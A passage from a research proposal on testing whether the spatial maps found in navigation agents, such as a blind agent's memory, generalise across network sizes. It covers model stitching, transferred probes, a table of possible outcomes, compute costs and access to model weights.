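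In the building study, a stitch trained for performance might turn the small network's memory into an instruction to go south. Researchers could detect this by giving the receiving network a new goal after the transfer, since a map would still be useful but an instruction wouldn't. The stitch must also be flexible enough to translate between the networks but not powerful enough to add abilities of its own, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) recommends. The blind agent's memory transplant would not meet this standard, because the whole second agent learned to use the memories.

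**Transferred probes** are the most direct test of whether two maps share a format. Researchers fit a linear translation from the large network's activations to the small one's, using one set of buildings and no map labels. They then apply the small network's map probe to the translated activations in new buildings. A full translation between 3,072 and 2,880 activations has about 8.8 million weights. Compressing both networks' activations to 128 components would reduce that to 16,384 weights and make the translation much harder to overfit.

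If a probe fails to transfer, a newly trained one may still detect the map, as Yin and colleagues found with depth in predicted views.

### What the possible outcomes would mean

The table shows how each outcome would bear on the four senses of "generalise". A dash means the outcome gives little information about that sense.

| Outcome | Presence | Format | Use | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes beat the baselines for places out of view at every size | For | – | – | – |
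| They do so only in small networks, although large ones navigate equally well | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Translated probes work across sizes and input formats | For | For | – | – |
| Every network has a decodable map, but translated probes fail | For | Against | – | – |
| Blocking a decoded corridor reroutes networks of every size | For | – | For | – |
| Only small networks reroute, although other edits work in large ones | For | – | Against | – |
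| At every size, maps are clearer in near-blind networks than in sighted ones | For | – | – | For |
| Large networks have equally clear maps whether or not they can see | For | – | – | Against |

The last two rows assume that the small near-blind networks have maps and the small sighted ones mostly don't, as Wijmans and colleagues' conjecture predicts. If the small sighted networks had clear maps too, that would already be evidence against the conjecture.

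Comparing these kinds of training would also help explain what causes maps to form. If networks trained with rewards had maps similar to those of predictors trained on paths to goals, the reward itself would matter little. If predictors trained on random walks had much better maps than both, varied experience would be a more likely cause than a need to reach goals.

The results could easily be mixed. For example, networks of every size might have maps and use them, but store them in formats that no linear transformation can convert into one another. The shared use of maps would still be an important similarity, but a method for reading the blind agent's memory would be of little use on a large model.

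### Cost and access to weights

Wijmans and colleagues trained the blind agent for about 2 billion steps on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per step. By that rule, the 150 runs would need about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations at 2 billion steps each, which would take 27 days on one GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

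The true cost would probably be several times higher, because recurrent networks rarely use a GPU's full capacity and describing each observation in text takes many tokens. A university group could still afford it. The 30 runs at 500 million parameters make up about three-quarters of the computation, so a cheaper pilot could leave them out.

Some controls would require much more computation. Wijmans and colleagues report that training an agent with memory limited to 128 steps takes 128 times as much computation. For larger networks, researchers would have to limit memory during testing instead of training.

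Even a model with 500 million parameters is far smaller than current language models. Published model families can extend the range. Pythia, for example, includes models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers could train each model further on the same text version of the buildings and probe it before and after. The models would differ in little besides size, though they are older and may be too weak for researchers to infer much about the newest ones.

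Shi and colleagues fixed their main test and expected effect size before downloading any Pythia weights. A map study should likewise fix its layers, tokens, probe sizes and thresholds in advance, because researchers could otherwise try many combinations until one worked.

Probing, patching and stitching require a model's weights, or at least a service that lets researchers read and change activations. Outside researchers have neither for most of the strongest models. They can forbid written reasoning, delete old observations or corrupt an external map, but they can't block attention to chosen tokens or edit a corridor in the decoded map. The companies that develop these models could run the full tests themselves, or let outside researchers submit probes and edits without releasing the weights.
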